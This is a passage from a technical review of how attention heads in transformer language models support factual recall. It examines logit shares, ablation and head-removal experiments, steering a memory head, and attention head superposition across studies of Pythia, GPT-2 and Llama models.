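dimensions is enough. Doubling the number of relations roughly doubles $d$, while doubling the number of subjects adds only a fixed amount. The proof again covers one layer and single-token subjects and relations. It allows the embeddings to take any values and assumes that every subject has a different answer to a given question. For pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues have only correlational evidence of this structure.

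Unlike selection, addition works only if the correct answer is the only attribute in both sets. For example, Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and worked in Paris, so a relation head that promotes all cities and a subject head that promotes everything true of Curie would leave "Warsaw" and "Paris" tied. Selection avoids the tie because each relation has its own block. Ravfogel and colleagues draw the answers to every question from the same pool, so promoting the category would not help at all.

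A real model could break the tie with heads for narrower categories, with gating, or by moving facts about Curie to the word "born" and combining them there, much as Pythia-6.9B moves an athlete's sport to the relation tokens. The ten relations that Chughtai and colleagues studied can't show which method models use, because none of their subjects has two different answers of the same kind. For example, athletes have a sport, a league and a country, and landmarks have a city, a country and a continent.

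## How much of correct recall a few heads account for

If a model adds up many contributions to reach "Apple", a small group of heads can matter in several ways. They may supply a large share of the answer's logit, the model may perform much worse without them, or they may be able to produce the answer by themselves.

A head can supply part of the support for an answer without being necessary or sufficient for it. Suppose five heads each add 2 to the logit of "Apple", while the rest of the model puts "Google" ahead by 5. "Apple" wins by 5, and each head supplies a fifth of its support. Removing any one head still leaves "Apple" ahead by 3, and no head is enough alone. If the rest of the model put "Google" ahead by 9, each head's share would be the same, but removing any one would change the answer.

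Chughtai and colleagues measured shares of the logit, then tested how much the prediction worsens when heads of one type no longer add to it directly. Elhelo and Geva removed heads from the computation altogether, which is a fuller test of whether the model needs them. There is much less evidence on whether a few heads are enough for correct recall.

### Shares of the logit

Across their prompts, Chughtai and colleagues divided the correct answer's logit in Pythia-2.8B, relative to the vocabulary average, among the components that write to the final position:

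| Component | Share of the logit |
|---|---|
| Subject heads | 18% |
| Relation heads | 24% |
| Mixed heads | 27% |
| MLP layers | 30% |

Attention heads supply about 70% of the total. The share that comes from the subject tokens is roughly between 18% and 45%, depending on how to divide the contribution of mixed heads, which read from both the subject and the relation.

These percentages are shares of the total support for the answer, not of its final logit, because they leave out several components that lower that logit. For example, if supporting components add 12 and suppressing ones subtract 2, the final logit is 10, and a group that adds 3 supplies 25% of the support but 30% of the final logit.

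Relation heads and MLP layers together supply more than half of the correct answer's logit, but they also raise the logits of the other possible answers. A component can therefore supply a large share of the logit without helping the model choose between candidates. To rank "basketball" above "tennis", the model depends on the smaller part of the logit that varies with the athlete.

The shares also combine all the heads of each type, so we can't use them to work out how few heads would be enough. Chughtai and colleagues also looked at the ten heads that contribute most to each prompt. Of these, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed heads. The balance depends on the relation. For sports, the top ten contain two subject heads, one relation head and seven mixed heads, while for the countries of landmarks they contain four subject heads, two relation heads and four mixed heads.

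### Self-repair and direct paths

Setting a head's output to zero and measuring the change in the answer can understate how much the head normally contributes, because later components make up for the missing head. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called this self-repair the hydra effect, and Chughtai and colleagues cite their work as evidence that it occurs in factual recall.

Self-repair is possible because later heads and MLPs read the residual stream to which the missing head would have written. Let $o_h$ be the head's output at the final position and $\Delta$ the resulting change in the combined output of all later components. Leaving LayerNorm aside, removing the head lowers the logit of token $t$ by

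$$o_h u_t - \Delta\, u_t$$

Suppose a head normally adds 3 to the logit of "Apple", and later components respond to its removal by adding 2 more than usual. The logit then falls by only 1, and a researcher who looked only at that fall would conclude that the head adds 1 rather than 3.

Chughtai and colleagues therefore cut only the direct path from each component to the logits. They took its output out of the final sum but let later components receive it as usual. This makes $\Delta$ zero, so the logit falls by the full $o_h u_t$. They did this for all components of one type at a time and measured the loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The table gives the original loss and its percentage increase for eight of their ten relations:

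| Relation | Original loss | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete's sport | 0.68 | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| Landmark's country | 0.51 | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| Country's capital | 1.41 | 67% | 206% | 91% | 223% |
| Athlete's league | 1.58 | 170% | 97% | 186% | 105% |
| Professor's university | 0.62 | 128% | 503% | 79% | 714% |
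| Food's main macronutrient | 1.60 | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |
| Product's company | 0.75 | 112% | 578% | 146% | 249% |
| Person's country | 1.16 | 197% | 235% | 101% | 256% |

If this is the usual cross-entropy loss, the original 0.68 for sports corresponds to a typical probability of about 51% for the right sport. Without the direct contributions of subject heads, that probability falls only to 45%, probably because mixed heads, which make up most of the top ten for sports, also read the athlete's name. For the countries of landmarks, the typical probability falls from 60% to 17%.

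The percentages are hard to compare between relations because the original losses differ so much. Removing subject heads raises the loss by 250% for landmarks and 191% for foods, but the absolute increases are 1.3 and 3.0.

In six of the eight relations, the largest increase in loss comes from cutting relation heads or MLPs. This is partly because the loss compares the right answer with the whole vocabulary, so it includes the effect of promoting a category, such as countries. Comparing only two countries would hide that effect, since both would be promoted.

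This test also adds limited information to the logit shares. Cutting a component's direct path subtracts its direct logit contributions, so apart from the effect of LayerNorm, the new loss can be calculated from those contributions for every token without running the test. The test measures how much the direct contributions affect performance, but it can't show how the rest of the model would respond if the component were removed. It also misses heads that matter because later components use their output, such as a head that copies an athlete's sport to a position where other heads use it.

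A head's direct contribution to an answer can differ greatly from its overall effect. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* ranked heads by how much they directly contribute to an answer found in a long text, and separately by activation patching, which also captures effects through later components. The two top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B.

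### Removing the heads that encode a relation

To test the overall effect, Elhelo and Geva ranked a model's heads for each relation by MAPS score, which measures from the weights alone how many of the relation's word pairs a head maps correctly. They then set the top heads' outputs to zero at the last token of prompts such as "The capital of France is" and let later components respond to the change.

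The researchers kept removing heads until accuracy reached zero, no head with a score above zero was left, or they had removed 150 heads (250 in Llama-3.1 70B). In Pythia 12B, which has 1,440 heads, that limit is about 10% of the total. For comparison, they removed the same number of heads at random from the rest of the model and averaged the results of five trials.

| Relation | Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads |
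|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | GPT-2 XL | 38 (3.2%) | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| | Pythia 6.9B | 45 (4.4%) | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| | Pythia 12B | 75 (5.2%) | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| | Llama-3.1 8B | 19 (1.9%) | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| | Llama-3.1 70B | 118 (2.3%) | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Product to company | GPT-2 XL | 73 (6.1%) | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| | Llama-3.1 8B | 12 (1.2%) | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
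| | Llama-3.1 70B | 59 (1.2%) | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

A search of Pythia 12B's weights identifies heads that can map a country to its capital. Removing these heads, 5% of the total, eliminates correct answers about capitals, while removing a random 5% has almost no effect. Self-repair, in which other heads compensate for the missing ones, evidently did not preserve the answers, possibly because the search finds every head that can do the mapping, including any that would normally take over when others fail.

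These 75 heads are a small part of the model but too many to call "a few". Many of them are also weak, since only 31 pass the 15% threshold for implementing the relation. Elhelo and Geva note that the scores for a relation vary widely across heads instead of being high for a small set and near zero elsewhere. The experiment does not show that recall normally uses all 75 heads, or rule out that a smaller set could have had the same effect.

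Control tests on other relations checked whether the heads matter for other tasks too. In Pythia 12B, removing the 75 heads for capitals barely changed average accuracy on two control tasks, from 0.89 to 0.90. But a task could serve as a control only if it shared fewer than 15% of the removed heads. This rule can exclude the most closely related tasks, such as naming a country's language, so the heads could still handle facts about countries in general.

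Other removals were less specific. In GPT-2 XL, removing 99 heads that map objects to categories, such as "tiger" to "animal", reduced accuracy on that task from 0.71 to 0.32, but it also reduced accuracy on the control task from 0.71 to 0.41.

Accuracy fell less in Llama-3.1, even though the researchers removed every relevant head they had identified. In the 8B model, 19 heads map at least one country to its capital, and 22% of answers were still correct after all 19 were removed. For a country's language, accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.49 in the 8B model and from 0.96 to 0.90 in the 70B model.

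For products and companies, the relation closest to our Beats Music example, removing every head with even one such mapping in its weights made almost no difference in either Llama model. Heads may extract the company from the enriched subject representation in a way that doesn't show up when researchers apply the same weights to raw embeddings. They may instead pass on the product's identity, from which MLPs derive the company, or other components may compensate for the missing heads. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it shows that the heads MAPS finds are not always the ones the model needs.

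Random heads are also a fairly weak comparison. Many heads do little on any given prompt, so removing them would do little harm. A stricter control would remove heads that write equally large outputs but have nothing to do with the relation.

### Heads that retrieve from the prompt

Removing a similar share of heads can leave recall intact if those heads serve another purpose. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* looks for heads that find answers in long texts when the answer requires some inference. For example, a head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki", the name of a character the text connects with the tower.

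The LOCOS method scores each head by the direct logit contribution it makes to the answer from the relevant passage, minus its average contribution from an equal length of other text. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 4% of the total, reduced a measure of overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to zero. Disabling the 50 heads chosen by the strongest competing method reduced it only to 0.292.

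The same intervention barely changed the model's recall from its weights. The tests included questions like which country Paris belongs to, 100 popular trivia questions and simple arithmetic. The pattern was similar in the other five models, from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families. Reading an answer from the prompt and recalling one from training therefore seem to depend on different sets of heads, even though both involve attending to an entity's name.

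This is less certain because of how the researchers disabled the heads. They replaced each head's query with a fixed average and left its keys, values and output weights unchanged. In a text of several thousand tokens, this stops a head from singling out the relevant passage, because its attention no longer depends on the question. But in a short question, a head that spreads its attention evenly still places a fair amount on the subject. And a head like L22H17 in Pythia-2.8B, whose attention to basketball players seems to depend mainly on their keys, might keep working almost normally. Setting the heads' outputs to zero would test their role in recall more directly.

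LOCOS also identifies heads whose support for the answer comes mostly from text outside the relevant passage. The researchers suggest that such heads may reflect associations from training. But disabling the 50 heads with the most negative scores harmed neither retrieval nor recall. These heads seem to supply part of the answer's logit without being necessary, though a negative score can also mean that a head lowers the answer's logit when it reads the passage.

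### Are a few heads enough?

Chughtai and colleagues describe each type of component as insufficient alone, but they did not run any type by itself. Their direct-path results offer some indirect evidence, because removing the MLPs' direct contributions lowers the typical probability of the right sport from 51% to about 2%, even though every attention head still contributes. So the heads alone don't give the right sport a high probability, though they may still rank it above other sports.

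A single head can be enough for an easier task. In a Google DeepMind experiment, a probe built from L16H20 replaced the later layers of Pythia-2.8B. But the probe chose among only three sports, so nothing else had to supply the category.

The knowledge circuits that Yao and colleagues isolated in GPT-2 Medium are closer to a full test, since they had to rank the answer within the whole vocabulary. But they include MLPs as well as heads, so their success shows that a small part of the model can do much of the recall, not that a few heads can do it alone.

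### Changing one head

Prompts that contradict a known fact make it easier to see the effect of one head, because the prompt and the model's training support different answers. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for Poland's capital. A model could repeat "London" from the prompt or recall "Warsaw" from training. They created 62,992 prompts by pairing countries with false capitals.

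To find heads that favour the recalled answer in Pythia-1.4B, they measured how much each of its 384 heads raised "Warsaw" relative to "London". They called the strongest one, L15H7, a memory head, and called a head that favours the answer in the prompt an in-context head. They then multiplied the chosen head's value vectors by a number $\alpha$. They used 200 examples to select the heads and the best values of $\alpha$.

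With $\alpha = -0.7$ for L15H7, the results on the full dataset changed considerably:

| | Original model | L15H7 multiplied by −0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the recalled capital | 43% | 4% |
| Gives the capital in the prompt | 26% | 86.2% |

The 39-percentage-point difference shows how strongly someone can steer the model through L15H7, not how much the model's recall normally depends on that head. Setting $\alpha$ to zero would remove the head, while a negative $\alpha$ reverses its contribution, so that it counts against the answer it normally supports. If the head usually adds 2 to the lead of "Warsaw" over "London", removing it lowers that lead by 2, but multiplying its contribution by −0.7 lowers the lead by 3.4.

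The share of prompts with the in-context answer rose by 60 points, but the model had originally given the recalled answer on only 43% of prompts. At least 17 points of the increase must therefore come from prompts where it had named neither city.

Strengthening the memory head had a much weaker effect, raising the share of recalled answers from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because MLPs also help recall facts, so attention alone may not be enough. Strengthening an in-context head raised the share of answers taken from the prompt by 12 percentage points and lowered the share of recalled answers by about 20.

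They also found that models recalled the true capital more often when the country appeared frequently in the training data. This relationship disappeared after they reversed L15H7. That could mean the effect of frequency passes through the head, but recall had fallen to 4%, which left little room for any trend.

L15H7 influences whether the model answers from memory or from context only for certain subjects. Its weights mainly promote geographical words. Applying the same change on CounterFact, which covers many kinds of facts, reduced both recalled and in-context answers and produced more invalid ones.

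Two of the memory heads that Yu and colleagues chose also appear in other studies of recall. Chughtai and colleagues classify one of them, L17H17 in Pythia-2.8B, as a subject head for countries. Huang and colleagues found that the other, L35H19 in GPT-2 XL, output information about the Philippines on one prompt and about a relation on another. This overlap suggests that at least some memory heads are also involved in ordinary recall.

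A head can also favour the true answer without retrieving it. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 Small on 10,000 prompts based on CounterFact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model ranked the false answer above the true one in 96% of them. Most attention layers favoured the false answer, but two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for most of the opposing effect in favour of the true one.

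These heads attended mainly to the word "Google" rather than "iPhone", as did the heads that promoted "Google". But they lowered the logit of "Google" instead of raising it, so "Apple" gained on it. Ortu and colleagues could also strengthen the true answer substantially by raising a few attention weights. Since an ordinary fact prompt contains no false answer to suppress, we can learn little from this effect about how the model recalls "Apple" in the first place.

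The method for finding memory heads has the same ambiguity. A head that adds 1 to the "Warsaw" logit and a head that subtracts 1 from the "London" logit have the same effect on the difference between the two logits. Measuring L15H7's effect on each logit separately would show whether it raises "Warsaw" or lowers "London". The geographical words in its weights are not enough to show this, because a head that suppresses cities would also have them.

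### How concentrated the relation signal is

Some relations may depend on fewer heads than others. Popovič and Färber studied this with classifiers that identify a prompt's relation from the outputs of attention heads. In Llama-3.1 8B, the classifiers were 91% accurate when given each head's whole output and 87% accurate when given the attention layer's undivided output, so the division into heads preserves useful information.

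The drop to 65% with only the subject token's part suggests that much of this signal comes from other tokens. In one example about a bridge crossing a river, words such as "crosses" contributed strongly to the classifier's decision.

To measure concentration, they calculated how much each head's features raised the predicted relation's score compared with its competitors. If $x_m$ is the value of feature $m$ and $\Delta w_m$ is the difference between its weight for the predicted relation and a weighted average for the others, then

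$$\text{HeadScore}_h = \sum_{m \in h} \Delta w_m x_m$$

They ranked heads by the absolute size of this score and counted how many it took to reach 95% of the total. Across 16 relations, the classifiers were more precise when fewer heads were needed. Precision was also higher for relations with a narrow range of possible answers, and for relations whose subject and answer have few other connections in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

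The classifier's scores varied widely between relations. For Llama-3.1 8B, it scored 99% for the constellation that a star belongs to but only 40% for the general relation "part of". The low score may be because the model itself has trouble recognising a vague relation, or because several relations between the same two entities overlap in its internal vectors. Popovič and Färber can't distinguish these explanations with their data.

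They also caution that concentration on a few heads describes the trained classifier, not the language model. A classifier can rely on five heads because they make its task easy, even if the model uses fifty. Removing the highest-scoring heads and checking whether the model still recalls the answer would show whether the model depends on them too.

### Attention head superposition

All these measurements treat the individual head as a meaningful unit. Researchers already doubt that single neurons in an MLP are meaningful units, because many respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. Attention head superposition extends this idea to heads, so that a combination of heads may perform a function together and each head may take part in many combinations.

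Jermyn, Olah and Henighan proposed the idea in 2023. Chughtai and colleagues' scheme, in which two heads extract three attributes, is an example.

When several heads attend to the same subject vector, the rest of the model receives only the sum of their outputs, which depends on the sum of their $W_{OV}$ matrices weighted by attention. If two heads always attend to the subject equally, training could add a matrix to one head's $W_{OV}$ and subtract it from the other's without changing the result, as long as neither exceeds its maximum rank. For example, two heads that together add 4 to the logit of "Apple" could contribute 3 and 1, or 6 and −2.

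In the second case, measuring each head separately would misrepresent what the pair does together. One head would seem to supply 150% of the pair's contribution. The other would seem to suppress the right answer, and removing it would make the model more confident in that answer.

Models often have several heads that appear to do the same job, which Chughtai and colleagues see as some indirect evidence for superposition. Superposition could also explain why GPT-2 Small has heads that copy names and others that suppress them in the same prompts, since the two kinds may form one unit. But the evidence is far from conclusive. Jermyn and colleagues later concluded that their own toy example was not quite a case of superposition, and Chughtai and colleagues did not find their own scheme in fact prompts.

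Still, if heads that promote the right answer work together with heads that suppress it, the logit shares for larger groups would exaggerate the role of the heads they count, because they leave out several suppressing components. The MAPS removals have a similar problem, because they target only the promoting heads. GPT-2 XL has 19 heads that suppress capitals and Pythia 12B has 5. Once the promoting heads are gone, any remaining suppressing heads can still push the correct capital down, which may explain part of the fall to zero. Removing both kinds together would show how much of the fall comes from the suppressing heads.
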